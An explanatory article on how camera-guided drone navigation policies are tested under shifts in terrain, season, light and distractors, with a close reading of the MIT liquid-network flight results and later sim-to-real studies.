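# Testing a Camera-Guided Drone Policy Outside Its Training Conditions: Terrain, Season, Light, Distractors and Distance

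## Camera-guided flight policies and what "out of distribution" means

A camera-guided flight policy is a computer program, usually a neural network, that turns images from a drone's camera into steering commands several times a second. Engineers fit the program to data from earlier flights rather than writing its steering rules by hand, and it tends to work in places like those where the data was collected. To test it more widely, researchers fly it in other scenery, in another season or with unfamiliar objects near the target, and count how often it succeeds. For instance, in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) trained policies at MIT on flights in the woods, then tested whether they could steer a drone to a camping chair on a lawn and on a brick patio.

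*FLYINGTRUST* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that is more common in quadrotors (drones with four rotors) than an end-to-end policy. One module interprets the sensor data, a planner computes a collision-free path and a controller follows it. An end-to-end policy goes from image to command in one step, which can shorten the delay between seeing an obstacle and reacting to it but leaves engineers without a map or a planned path to inspect when a flight goes wrong.

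### Learning from a pilot

Many flight policies are trained by imitation learning. A human pilot flies the task while a computer stores each camera image and the pilot's command at that moment. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the policy until its output for each image is close to the pilot's command, typically by minimising the average squared difference between the two. The simplest form, which uses only the pilot's recordings, is called behaviour cloning. Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012), in *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, started from such recordings for a 420-gram quadrotor that moved forward among trees at a fixed speed, so the policy chose only how fast to move left or right.

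A single image does not show how fast the drone is turning or approaching an object. Many policies therefore use a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state and updates it with each new image, so that earlier images influence the present command. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard example, learned gates control what the memory cell stores and clears. A GRU-ODE combines another gated network with a differential equation, so that its state changes continuously. The MIT experiment also used two versions of liquid networks, which are small recurrent networks whose speed of response depends on their input. The neural circuit policy (NCP) has four sparsely connected layers modelled on the nervous system of a roundworm, and a computer must solve its equations numerically at each step. The closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) replaces that calculation with a direct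 formula, which is faster. In all the MIT policies, a convolutional network, a standard type of image-processing network, reduced each image to 128 numbers for the recurrent part.

### Closed loop and compounding error

A flight policy affects its own next input, because each command moves the drone and changes the camera's view. This is called a closed loop, and a flight in which the policy has control is a closed-loop test. The standard theory of learning from examples does not cover this case, because it assumes that predictions do not affect later inputs. That assumption suits a spam filter, since misjudging one email does not affect which email arrives next.

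Ross and colleagues describe how a policy that imitates a pilot goes wrong among trees. A competent pilot turns away from a tree early, so most of the recordings show straight flight with trees off to the side. The policy imitates the pilot imperfectly, turns a little late, and brings the drone closer to a tree than the pilot ever came. Avoiding the tree now takes a hard turn, but the recordings contain none, so the policy has no example to imitate when the correct command matters most. Researchers call this growth of small mistakes into large ones compounding error.

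In an invented example, a policy issues ten commands a second for 30 seconds, 300 in all, and gives a wrong command once in a thousand on images like the pilot's. If wrong commands had no effect on later images, a flight would contain 0.3 of them on average. If the first wrong command instead took the drone to views absent from the recordings, where every later command was wrong too, the average across all flights would rise to about 41, although only about 26 percent of flights would contain any error. In the theoretical result that Ross and colleagues cite, the gap between the policy's commands and the correct ones can grow by up to a factor of T, the number of time steps, which is 300 here.

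That factor is not an upper limit for every system. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when commands vary continuously, as a drone's velocities do, even if the machine is stable. It also gives preliminary evidence that expert recordings with good coverage avoid the problem. In the experiments with simulated moving bodies in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), the error of behaviour cloning also depended strongly on the length of the task. The paper suggests that the main cause is misspecification rather than a shortage of recordings. Misspecification means that no setting of the policy's internal numbers reproduces the expert. This could happen if a pilot on the ground reacts to a branch that the drone's camera cannot resolve, and more recordings from the same camera would not fix it.

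A low error on recorded images is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy flies. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes the error on the expert's data from the error along the path the policy takes when it has control.

One remedy is to record the correct commands for situations where the policy goes wrong. In DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, the policy flies the drone while the pilot moves a joystick that has no effect on the flight. The computer stores the pilot's commands with the images, adds them to the earlier recordings and trains a new policy on everything. Ross and colleagues repeated this three times. In an indoor arena with plastic trees, the pilot had to intervene in fewer scenarios after each round and in none after the last. But pilots who could not see the effect of their commands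 tended to turn too hard, so the team added a line on the screen to show where each command would lead, and let pilots give their commands afterwards on video slowed to a third of its speed. Pilots also took over before likely crashes, which kept the most dangerous views out of the data. Chahine and colleagues trained offline on pilot recordings and artificial sequences made from them, without such corrections in flight.

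### Which distribution, and in which respect

The training distribution is the range of situations in a policy's training data, including any artificially altered images the engineers added, together with how often each situation occurs. A shift is a stated difference between training and test conditions. A test condition is out of distribution if it lies outside the training distribution in some stated respect. The respect must be stated because no two outdoor photographs match in every pixel, so if a new image were enough, every test flight would be out of distribution.

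Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, object that researchers use the term ambiguously, and that people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They offer authors a template for stating the scope of the shift they studied. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, make a similar complaint about the word "unseen" in work on household robots: a new kitchen may differ from the training kitchens in its whole layout or only in the colour of the countertop. Their definitions compare a test with individual demonstrations in a named dataset:

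- The test is in distribution if some demonstration matches it both in its opening image and in the correct sequence of actions.
- The test requires visual generalisation if some demonstration contains the correct actions, but none of those demonstrations also matches the image.
- The test requires behavioural generalisation if no demonstration contains the correct actions.

Whether a task counts as a visual or behavioural change depends on the dataset it is compared with. Gao and colleagues compared 35 benchmark tasks with a large public collection of robot demonstrations and found none with exactly the right behaviour, so every task counted as a behavioural change relative to that collection. Many of the same tasks differed only visually, or not at all, from a small set of base tasks that the benchmark's designers had added to the training data.

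Drone tests also show that the same room can be out of distribution for one policy but not for another. *Flying on Imagination* (Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis, 2026) trained navigation policies by trial and error in a simulated room with five box-shaped obstacles, using images that record distance instead of colour. One policy trained with the obstacles always in the same places, and another with new random positions in every episode. The first policy's success rate fell from 99.5 percent on its fixed layout to 75.0 percent on random layouts, which were out of distribution for it. The second policy succeeded in 88.0 percent of episodes on random layouts and 91.5 percent on the fixed layout, which was similar to those it had trained on.

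How a test differs from the training data matters as much as which dataset was used. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) separates changes in what the camera records from changes in what an expert would do. Dimmer light or a differently coloured surface changes the images but not the correct action. Clutter that blocks the robot's way changes both. A more slippery surface may change the correct action without changing the images. For a drone, replacing the trees behind the target with a brick wall is a purely visual shift, while a branch across the flight path also changes the correct command. The aircraft can also differ from the one used in training. Li and colleagues built a simulated benchmark of 36 quadrotor types and seven scenes because the same navigation program can succeed on one aircraft and fail on another with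 less thrust or slower rotation.

In closed-loop flight, the separation between a change in what the camera sees and a change in the actions required holds strictly only at the start. If new scenery causes a wrong command, the drone may drift to a position from which the pilot never had to recover. The policy then needs actions that are missing from the recordings, even though the test initially changed only the scenery.

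Situations that are rare in the training data differ from those outside its range, and the forest flights of Ross and colleagues included both. The pilot's first recordings had no hard turns close to a trunk. Branches and bushes appeared in the training data, but rarely, and the pilot himself had trouble telling them from the background. In the sparser of the two forest areas, branches, leaves and similar obstacles accounted for 31.7 percent of the trained policy's failures. Training minimises average error, to which rare cases contribute little, so a policy can score well on its recordings and still handle rare cases badly. More recording of the same kind will add examples of these cases, but not of manoeuvres the pilot never performs.

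### A new tree, snow and altered brightness

Suppose a young tree has grown in the training wood since the pilot's flights. If it stands off to one side, the image is new, but the correct command is unchanged and the recordings already show many trees in many positions, so the scenery is still within the training distribution. If the tree stands between the drone and its target, the drone must fly around it. For a policy whose recordings show only clear approaches, that action is out of distribution. The policy of Ross and colleagues had learned from flights that avoided many trees, so new trunks were a familiar problem. In a separate test area, slightly denser than the training area, it flew about 100 metres without a crash, which was as far as the radio link allowed. When Chahine and colleagues moved their chair to a neighbouring part of the woods, they described the test as a shift in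 scenery in one passage and as the same training distribution in another. Both descriptions can be right, because the background was new but the landscape was of the same type.

Snow in the same wood is not out of distribution with respect to season if the training set already included winter images, even if the wood looks very different. Whether the training set covers the snow itself depends on what those images show. Winter images with bare branches and brown ground do not cover snow, and images of snow under an overcast sky do not cover the glare of snow in sunshine. If the pilot recorded one target only in winter and another only in summer, the training set includes both seasons and both targets but not the summer target in snow. If the training set includes only a few snowy images, snow is a rare condition within the training range, and a failure there means something different from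 a failure in conditions absent from training.

Image augmentation adds altered copies of recorded images to the training set, such as darker ones, usually with the pilot's command unchanged. The unchanged command is correct only if the alteration would not have made the pilot steer differently. An engineer who shifts the target within the picture must compute a new command. Suppose every flight took place at midday and only the augmented copies are as dark as the test images. The test brightness is then inside the training distribution, which includes the altered images, but outside the range of the recorded flights. Real dusk also differs from a darkened midday photograph because the shadows are longer, the colours change and the camera produces more noise. A test at dusk can therefore be in distribution for average brightness but out of distribution for the direction of the light.

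### Two ways to score robustness

Once researchers have named the shift, they can score a policy by its success rate under the shift, which is the share of test flights in the changed conditions that succeed. They can also score it by the drop, which is its success rate in familiar conditions minus its success rate under the shift.

Ranking policies by their success rate in new conditions can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much their success rate drops from the training conditions. Suppose policy A succeeds in 95 percent of flights in the training wood and 70 percent on a lawn, while policy B succeeds in 60 percent and 55 percent. A is 15 points better on the lawn, but it drops by 25 points and B by only 5, so B is more robust by that measure. A is still the better choice for flights over lawns. The drop is useful for finding out how far a policy's performance depends on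 familiar surroundings.

Such reversals occur in real data, though small samples can produce them too. On the lawn at MIT, the LSTM's success rate fell from 82.5 to 62.5 percent, and the GRU-ODE's fell from 50 to 32.5 percent. The LSTM did far better on the lawn, but the GRU-ODE had the smaller drop, 17.5 points against 20. With 40 flights in each condition, that difference in drop is equivalent to one flight. As a proportion, the GRU-ODE's drop was larger, at 35 percent of its success rate in familiar conditions, compared with about 24 percent for the LSTM. Anyone reporting a drop should therefore specify whether it is in percentage points or in proportion to the starting rate.

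Zanatta and colleagues doubled the number of obstacles from five to ten in simulation, running 200 episodes per condition. A policy trained on one fixed layout and a policy trained on five fixed layouts then had nearly equal success rates, 54.5 and 55.5 percent. The first had dropped 45 points and the second 33, because they had started from 99.5 and 88.5 percent on their training layouts. The lower a policy's starting rate, the less it can drop, and a policy that fails every flight in both conditions has a drop of zero.

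## Changing the terrain: from the training woods to a lawn and a patio

Chahine and colleagues flew each of six networks 40 times at each of four sites, 960 flights in all. Two of the sites were in the woods, one was a lawn on MIT's campus and one was a brick patio. The target, the starting distance and the scoring rules were the same at every site. A 2024 follow-up from the same laboratory builds on the results.

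### The drone, the recordings and the six networks

The aircraft was a DJI M300 RTK, a commercial quadrotor, with a forward-facing camera on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps the picture level when the drone tilts. An onboard computer ran the policy and sent the desired speeds and turning rate to the manufacturer's flight controller, which adjusted the four rotors. The policy therefore steered the drone but did not have to keep it balanced. Its only input was a sequence of colour images, 256 pixels wide and 144 high, with no label showing which object was the target.

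A pilot recorded long flights in the woods, moving between five targets that included a camping chair, a storage box and a radio-controlled car. After reaching one target, the pilot had to search for the next, and images from these searches do not make clear which way the drone should go. The team therefore extracted each approach to a target as a separate sequence and added these sequences to the set of full recordings.

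The team also made artificial approaches from single photographs. A computer cropped each photograph repeatedly, making each crop smaller and moving it towards the target, then enlarged all the crops to the same size. In order, the crops look like frames from a flight that centres the target and moves closer to it. The computer set the turning command to 0.01 times the target's horizontal distance from the centre in pixels, so a chair 50 pixels off centre produced a command of 0.5. Each sequence also included still frames with a command of zero, to teach the policy to stop. The artificial sequences enlarged the training set more than 2.5 times, but they added no new terrain because all the photographs came from the pilot's flights in the woods.

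Besides the LSTM, the GRU-ODE and the two liquid networks, NCP and CfC, the team tested two other designs. An ODE-RNN is a simple recurrent network whose internal state follows a differential equation between images. A temporal convolutional network (TCN) applies filters across a run of recent images and has no internal state of this kind. Every policy had a convolutional network of the same design in front, but learned its own weights for it. The team trained each policy first on all five targets and then on sequences that contained only one. For each design, an automatic search compared settings over 40 rounds and kept those with the lowest error on recorded data, without testing them in flight.

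### Forty flights at each site

The team chose a red camping chair as the target in these tests because it fills much of the picture while the drone is still at a safe distance. Each flight began about 10 metres from the chair, at a slightly different height. The chair appeared on the left, in the centre and on the right of the first image equally often.

A flight counted as a success if the drone settled within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. It counted as a failure if the chair left the picture and the drone could not recover, or if the drone did not reach the chair within 30 seconds. The time limit was for rare flights in which the drone hovered with the chair in sight but never approached it.

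The four sites differed as follows:

- In the Training Woods, the chair stood roughly where it had stood in the pilot's recordings, but the light and wind were different.
- In the Alternative Woods, it stood in a neighbouring part of the woods, in front of a different background.
- The Urban Lawn had grass and a few trees, as well as buildings, windows and large reflective metal structures that cast geometric shadows.
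- The Urban Patio was paved with brick and surrounded by man-made structures of many shapes and colours, and the team placed other chairs in view.

The table gives each network's successes out of 40 flights, with the success rate in brackets:

| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 34 (85%) | 38 (95%) | 36 (90%) | 27 (67.5%) |
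| NCP (liquid) | 40 (100%) | 38 (95%) | 23 (57.5%) | 21 (52.5%) |
| LSTM | 33 (82.5%) | 37 (92.5%) | 25 (62.5%) | 11 (27.5%) |
| ODE-RNN | 25 (62.5%) | 33 (82.5%) | 7 (17.5%) | 10 (25%) |
| GRU-ODE | 20 (50%) | 7 (17.5%) | 13 (32.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| TCN | 3 (7.5%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Each cell covers 40 flights, so one flight is worth 2.5 percentage points. The CfC had the best record away from the woods, with 36 successes on the lawn and 27 on the patio. It succeeded 34 times in the Training Woods, so its measured performance did not drop on the lawn.

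The other liquid network, the NCP, did much worse on the lawn, where it succeeded in 23 of 40 flights, down 42.5 percentage points from its perfect record in the Training Woods. The LSTM succeeded in 25 flights on the lawn, so the claim by Chahine and colleagues that both liquid networks outperformed the other models is true on the patio but not for the NCP on the lawn. In the two woods, the CfC led the LSTM by only one flight each time. The gap between liquid and conventional networks was clearest on the patio, where the two liquid networks had 27 and 21 successes and the LSTM had 11. Because the samples are small, a statistical analysis is needed to judge how much these gaps mean.

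The new background in the woods had no visible effect overall. The six networks together had 155 successes out of 240 in the Training Woods and 153 in the Alternative Woods. Three networks did better in the Alternative Woods, with the ODE-RNN gaining eight successes and the LSTM and the CfC gaining four each, but the GRU-ODE lost 13. The combined total fell to 104 on the lawn and 76 on the patio.

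One possible reason is that even the test in the Training Woods involved some shift, because the light and wind had changed since the pilot's flights. The chair may also have stood out better at the new spot, or the air may have been calmer there. Chance could account for some of the smaller changes.

The order of difficulty among the sites also varied by network. The GRU-ODE did better on the lawn than in the Alternative Woods, and the ODE-RNN did slightly better on the patio than on the lawn. If the four sites formed a single scale from easy to hard, every network's success rates would tend to follow the same order. The TCN's results add almost no evidence on this point because it succeeded only three times in the Training Woods, so its zeros elsewhere could reflect a failure to learn the task at all. Chahine and colleagues concluded that both the TCN and the GRU-ODE had failed to learn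 the task.

### Why a new site is a bundle of changes

The drop in performance from the woods to the lawn may not be due to terrain alone, because a new site changes many things at once, and any of them could cause a failure. On the lawn, the background contained straight edges and windows instead of trunks and leaves. Metal surfaces reflected sunlight, buildings cast sharp-edged shadows, and the hour and the wind varied between flights. The patio changed the colours again, since a red chair contrasts strongly with grass but less with reddish brick.

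Wind is a further complication because it moves the drone as well as the scenery. A gust can push the drone sideways, so that the chair shifts towards the edge of the image and the policy has to turn back towards it. A policy might recognise the chair well on a lawn and still lose it because its corrections are too weak. The score would count this as the same failure as steering towards a window.

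If a test changes the terrain and the light together, a team can blame the wrong one for a drop in performance. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of flights in the woods and 88 percent on a lawn when it is cloudy. In bright sun, it succeeds in 60 percent in the woods and 58 percent on the lawn. Moving to the lawn lowers the success rate by 2 percentage points, while bright sun lowers it by 30. A team that flew in the woods only under cloud and on the lawn only in sun would measure a fall from 90 to 58 percent, and might well attribute it to the lawn. To separate the two effects, the team would need flights in all four combinations of terrain and light.

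Such a design is difficult outdoors because researchers can't control the weather. They can partly make up for this by flying several sessions at each site, where a session is a group of trials under the same weather and setup. If the success rate on one lawn varies as much between a calm morning and a windy afternoon as it does between the lawn and the woods, then the site itself explains little of the variation.

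Bundling is less of a problem when comparing networks at one site. If every network is tested in the same mix of light and wind, the ranking is fair for that mix, even though nobody knows which part of it affected the results. But if one network flies in the morning and another in the afternoon, the ranking partly reflects differences in the weather.

In MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* (2023), Daniela Rus, one of the researchers, said that the team could teach a drone to find an object in a forest and then use the same model in urban settings. That claim is broader than any single column of the table. The CfC's 36 successes on the lawn support it for one network and one lawn. In the same article, Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the performance remarkable but said its wider value would depend on confirmation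 in other experiments.

### From a reconstructed room to a lawn

In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) tested a larger change between training and test conditions, using policies trained on no real flights or outdoor scenery. The team took 430 phone photographs of an indoor flight room and turned them into a three-dimensional model by Gaussian splatting, which represents a place as millions of small, soft-edged patches of colour. A computer fits the patches to the photographs and can then draw the place from new viewpoints. The team added a red and a blue sphere as targets and connected the model to a physics simulator, so that each simulated movement produced the matching view.

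The task was to fly to the sphere, stop in front of it and turn left if it was red or right if it was blue. A control program that knew the exact positions of the drone and the target replaced the human pilot. The team started every simulated flight with the target at the edge of the camera image, so each demonstration included a recovery.

The team compared an LSTM with three versions of the CfC. Two of these learned from images at a fixed rate, one at three per second and the other at nine. The third, the best of the group, learned from images at irregular intervals, with rates between one and ten per second. For the real flights, the team used the same model of drone as in 2023 and replaced the spheres with cardboard discs on a tripod. Each flight started 4 to 5 metres away and succeeded if the drone hovered 1 to 1.5 metres from the disc and then turned the correct way. Quach and colleagues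 ran 100 trials per policy in the simulated room, 40 in the real room and 40 on the outdoor lawn. The success rates below for the simulated room refer to the first target of each run.

| Policy | Simulated room (100 trials) | Real room (40 trials) | Outdoor lawn (40 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| Liquid, 3 images per second | 79% | 55% | not tested |
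| Liquid, 9 images per second | 64% | 55% | not tested |
| LSTM | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

The real-room tests in the middle column make this design more informative than going straight from simulation to the lawn. The best liquid policy lost 21 points between the simulated room and the real one, but that step also changed the camera, the target's shape and the aircraft, from a tiny simulated quadrotor to a large real one. It lost another 25 points between the real room and the lawn, where the drone, the discs and the protocol stayed the same. The second loss is therefore the better estimate of the new location's effect, although the lawn introduced new scenery, sunlight and wind together.

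The change in terrain explains little of the LSTM's zero success rate on the lawn. Before the team moved outdoors, its success rate had already fallen from 72 to 12.5 percent, or five successes out of 40, in the real version of the room it was trained in.

Red discs accounted for eight of the ten successes the liquid policy lost between the room and the lawn. In 20 flights per colour at each site, its successes fell from 16 to 8 with red discs, but only from 14 to 12 with blue. Quach and colleagues point out that background light, tree shade and reflections from buildings changed how the targets looked. If sunlight altered the appearance of red more than blue, part of the loss came from the target's changed appearance rather than the unfamiliar background. There were too few flights to tell.

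Another test by the same team comes closer to changing only the images. They trained the four types of policy on plain, unrealistic pictures from the physics simulator, then tested them in the Gaussian-splatting version of the room. The drone's simulated physics and its task stayed the same. The policies reached the first target and turned correctly in only 3 to 23 percent of 100 runs. In the plain simulator, two of the liquid policies had averaged dozens of targets in a row. A change in appearance alone can therefore ruin a liquid policy's performance, at least when its training images look as artificial as these did.

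The team also retrained the best liquid design five times in the plain simulator. Two of the resulting policies averaged about 94 consecutive targets out of a possible 100, while the other three averaged between 4 and 8. A success rate at a site therefore applies only to the policy tested, and another policy trained from the same design could score very differently. For the real drone flights, the team chose the policy of each design with the lowest error on held-out recordings.

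At another campus location, the best liquid policy also flew past five targets in a row. If it had the 50 percent chance at each target measured on the lawn, and the attempts were independent, it would complete all five about 3 percent of the time. The flight shows that the policy can complete such a course, but the 40 lawn trials are a better guide to how often it succeeds.

Quach and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the 2023 experiment, changed the task, the training data and the targets. Their results fit the earlier finding that a CfC transfers better than an LSTM, but the team did not repeat the flights from woods to lawn, and it is not the independent group that Lomuscio's condition would suggest. They warn that large differences between training and the real world can severely reduce performance, and that varying the training scenes is still essential for bridging them.

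### Outdoor transfer in 2026

By 2026 several groups had trained policies wholly or mostly in simulation and then flown them outdoors. Their success rates ranged from about half of flights to all of them, but the tasks differ too much to rank these rates against each other or against the results from the MIT lawn.

The perfect score comes from Dutta, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for approaching a goal point and penalties for coming close to obstacles. Early in training, it also received a reward for staying near the best path, which a planning program had computed in advance. Later the team removed that reward and trained the policy in increasingly difficult settings with pillars, panels and walls.

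Unlike the MIT policies, this policy received an image of distances instead of colours, produced by a stereo camera, which compares the views from two lenses. It also received the direction and distance to the goal, so it did not have to recognise a chair or any other target. Grass and brick look alike in a distance image if they are equally far away, which removes much of what made the lawn and patio unfamiliar. Poor light could still add noise to the distances.

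Dutta and colleagues tested the policy in an open field and in a courtyard with uneven ground, a sculpture, a pond, trees and buildings. They set up pillars in three layouts and flew the drone through them at up to 3 metres per second, in crosswinds of up to 14 kilometres per hour. The drone weighed about ten times as much as the simulated one. In 18 trials, 12 in the field and six in the courtyard, it estimated its position by visual-inertial odometry, which adds up movements estimated from camera images and motion sensors, and gradually drifts. In six more courtyard trials, it used satellite positioning.

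All 24 trials counted as successes. The rule required the drone to stop within 1 metre of the goal, as measured by the same positioning device that guided the policy. When measured by tape, the drone's average distance from the goal was 2.27 metres in the 18 trials with odometry and 0.81 metres in the six with satellite positioning. The 18 odometry trials formed nine pairs, one for each combination of layout and starting side. The average taped distance in every pair was more than 1 metre, so at least one flight in each pair, or nine of the 18, would have failed under a rule based on the tape measure.

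The error came mainly from the positioning device, and the policy steered around the pillars in every counted trial. The result is good evidence that obstacle avoidance carried over to two outdoor sites and a much heavier aircraft, but weaker evidence of accurate arrival. The policy had trained on the same type of obstacle, although the arrangement of the pillars was new. In simulation, at the same maximum speed, it had succeeded in 989 of 1,000 runs, so there was little room for the outdoor flights to reveal a drop.

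Success rates are lower where a policy must also find an object or follow an instruction. *AutoFly* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model, a policy that takes images and a written instruction as input. It reached its targets in 60 percent of flights in an indoor laboratory and 55 percent in a campus forest with irregular trees and swaying branches. Each setting had ten target objects and 20 trials per object. The small gap suggests that the forest was not much harder for this policy than the laboratory, but the two settings differed in obstacles as well as scenery. The team trained the policy on simulated and real data in a ratio of ten to one. Indoors, success was 10 percent with the real data alone and rose to 25 and then 60 percent as the team added simulated data.

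*OpenFlyV2* (2026) reports 100 outdoor trials of another such model, which had to fly to one landmark or to two in a given order. Two of the four sites had contributed reconstructed scenes to the training data, and two were new. The model succeeded in 48 percent of trials across all sites and instructions. This pooled rate doesn't show whether new terrain lowered the success rate, or by how much. If the trials were divided equally between familiar and new sites, the model could have succeeded in 48 percent of trials at both, or in 70 percent at the familiar sites and 26 percent at the new ones.

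Other groups have concentrated on forests. In *Zero-Shot UAV Navigation in Forests via Relightable 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026), a policy with a single ordinary camera flew among trees in several forests at up to 10 metres per second, after training only in reconstructed scenes. Like the MIT policies, it relied on a camera rather than distance measurements, but its task was to avoid trees, not to find a chair. *PILOT* (2026) describes a simulation-trained policy that flew about 15 metres through a wooded area to a target point and also flew at a second outdoor site with pillars. The paper presents these flights as evidence that the approach is feasible in practice, which is a more modest claim than a success rate.

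*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports flights indoors and in outdoor forests, offers one way to make sites easier to compare. For the indoor tests, the team scored each obstacle course for traversability, then flew ten trials for every combination of course and speed. At 7 metres per second, the policy succeeded in every trial on the two easier courses, but in 90 and 80 percent of trials on the two hardest. A traversability score describes how obstacles restrict movement, so it would not separate the MIT lawn from the patio, which differed mainly in what the camera recorded.

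## Changing the season and the light

A wood looks different in January than in July at any hour of the day. In January the deciduous trees are bare, so the camera records thin, dark branches against the sky instead of a green canopy, and more daylight reaches the ground. The ground is brown instead of green, or white if snow has fallen. Snow also reflects light upwards, which brightens shadows and the undersides of objects.

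The light also changes within hours. Cloud dims it and removes sharp shadows, and on a clear day the shadows point west in the morning and east in the afternoon. A low sun can shine into the lens or glare off a plastic chair. Daylight turns orange towards sunset and is bluish in the shade, so a red chair's colour varies in the picture. Automatic exposure also affects the image. In front of bright snow, the camera darkens the whole picture, including the chair. At dusk, it exposes each image for longer, which causes blur, or amplifies the signal, which causes noise.

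The height of the sun depends on both the date and the hour. At Boston's latitude, the midday sun stands about 71 degrees above the horizon in late June and 24 degrees in late December. A chair one metre tall casts a midday shadow of about 35 centimetres in June and 2.2 metres in December. But the sun is also at 24 degrees in the early morning and late afternoon in June, so a pilot who recorded at those hours has long shadows in the training set, though no snow or bare branches. If a policy does worse on a January afternoon than it did at noon in July, the cause could be the season, the light or both.

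### The claim about summer and winter

In the MIT News article on the 2023 experiment, Daniela Rus said the team could teach a drone to find an object in a forest in summer and then use the model in winter. To show this, the team would need a policy trained without winter images.

The training set of Chahine and colleagues included winter images. The paper shows sample frames from the pilot's flights in a grid, with a row for each target and a column each for summer, autumn and winter. This layout suggests that the team filmed all three targets in all three seasons. The published file of recordings is also named "devens snowy". The team used that file for the first round of training and a subset showing only the chair for the second. The paper does not give the share of winter images in either set.

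The training distribution therefore included winter, although it may have been rare. A winter flight in the same woods would have tested the policies in a season they had already trained on.

The main text also gives no success rate for winter flights or for any other season. It reports results by site and does not name the season of the flights in the Training Woods. The grass on the lawn was green, so those flights were not over snow. According to the main text, the seven supplementary tables cover network settings, training details and further tests with a rotated or half-covered chair, a series of chairs and a moving chair, but it does not describe any of them as a comparison of seasons. In the abstract of *Robust Flight Navigation with Liquid Neural Networks*, a thesis from the same project, Kao (2022) claims that the policies transferred to new environments with drastic changes in scenery,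 but the abstract gives no results by season either.

The introduction to the 2023 paper mentions changes from wild to urban landscapes "across multiple seasons", which fits a project that recorded and flew at different times of year. The published results show that policies trained on several seasons could reach a chair at new sites, but not that a policy trained only in summer could do so in winter. The variety of seasons in the training set may have helped on the lawn and the patio, because a policy cannot rely on green leaves around the target if some of its training recordings show bare trees.

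### A test that would isolate the season

To isolate the effect of the season, a team would first remove all winter recordings from the training set, along with the artificial approaches cropped from winter photographs, since these contain the same snow and branches. After training the policy, the team would fly it to the same chair, in the same spot and from the same distance, in summer and in winter.

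The light should be as similar as possible in the two sets of flights. Overcast days are convenient because they have no sharp shadows. In sunshine, the team could fly in the late afternoon in summer and at midday in winter, when the sun is at about the same height. The shadows would still point in different directions, so the team might need to move the starting point or choose a different hour.

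Even then, a lower success rate in winter would not prove that the missing recordings were to blame. A leafless wood gives less shelter from the wind, and batteries deliver less power in the cold. Winter could also make the task easier, since a red chair stands out against snow. The team would therefore need a second policy, trained on the same number of recordings but with winter included. The success rates in this table are invented:

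| Training set | Summer flights | Winter flights |
|---|---|---|
| Without winter | 90% | 50% |
| With winter | 90% | 80% |

In winter, performance drops by 10 percentage points for the policy trained on winter images and by 40 for the policy trained without them. The 30-point difference is the estimated effect of leaving winter images out of the training set. If the team had tested only the policy trained without winter images, it would have attributed the whole 40-point drop to unfamiliar scenery.

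As with terrain, each season would need several sessions. The team should also train several policies on each training set, because Quach and colleagues found large differences between retrained policies, and such differences could easily be mistaken for an effect of season.

The summer and winter flights would be about half a year apart, and in that time the chair might fade or the team might replace the camera. A quicker version is to fly both policies on the same winter days, in alternating order. This leaves out the summer comparison but still measures whether winter recordings help in winter. The MIT team published its recordings, which cover at least three seasons, so they could be a starting point if someone can sort the flights by date or appearance.

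### Altering recorded images

Researchers can test some effects of light without waiting for the weather, by altering recorded images on a computer. Chahine and colleagues did this in an offline stress test using ten recordings from earlier flights, five from the training environment and five from the urban tests. Different types of network had steered the drone in these flights.

The test worked as follows:

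1. A computer altered every image in a recording by the same rule, for example by making it brighter.
2. The network processed the original images and then the altered ones, and the computer stored the velocities that it commanded each time.
3. The computer turned each series of velocities into a path. It multiplied each velocity by the time until the next image and added up the resulting small movements, a method called forward Euler integration.
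4. It measured the distance between the end points of the two paths.

Ignoring the drone's rotation, this distance is D = |Σ(vₖ − v′ₖ)Δt|, where vₖ and v′ₖ are the velocities commanded for the original and altered versions of image k, and Δt is the time between images. If brighter images shift a network's commanded velocity 0.2 metres per second to the left for five seconds, the end point moves by 1 metre. If the shift is to the left for half of that time and equally to the right for the other half, the end point doesn't move, although the two paths are half a metre apart in the middle.

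The team added random noise, shifted the brightness, and multiplied the contrast and saturation (the vividness of the colours), testing each change at several strengths. The CfC's end points moved least under all four changes. The NCP also did well with noise, brightness and contrast, but changes in saturation affected it more. The LSTM was among the most stable of the conventional networks.

These results depend partly on the images used in training, because the team had already applied the same four kinds of alteration to the training set:

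- It shifted the brightness by a random amount between 0 and 0.4 times the maximum pixel value.
- It multiplied the contrast by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4.
- It multiplied the saturation by a random factor in the same range.
- It added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every image.

In the stress test, the lowest factor for contrast and saturation was 0.5, just outside the training range. The other three factors for each were above 1, and any of them up to 1.4 repeated an alteration from training, as did brightness shifts up to 0.4 and noise at the training level. At those strengths, the test could still compare the networks, but it measured how well the policies had learned to cope with familiar alterations, not how they performed outside the training distribution.

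The training alterations also had gaps. As the paper describes them, the brightness shifts ran only upwards from zero, so they never darkened an image. The brightness, contrast and saturation settings stayed the same throughout each sequence. The policies therefore saw whole flights that were brighter or duller than the original, but the alterations did not train them for light that changes during a flight, such as when a drone flies from shade into sun.

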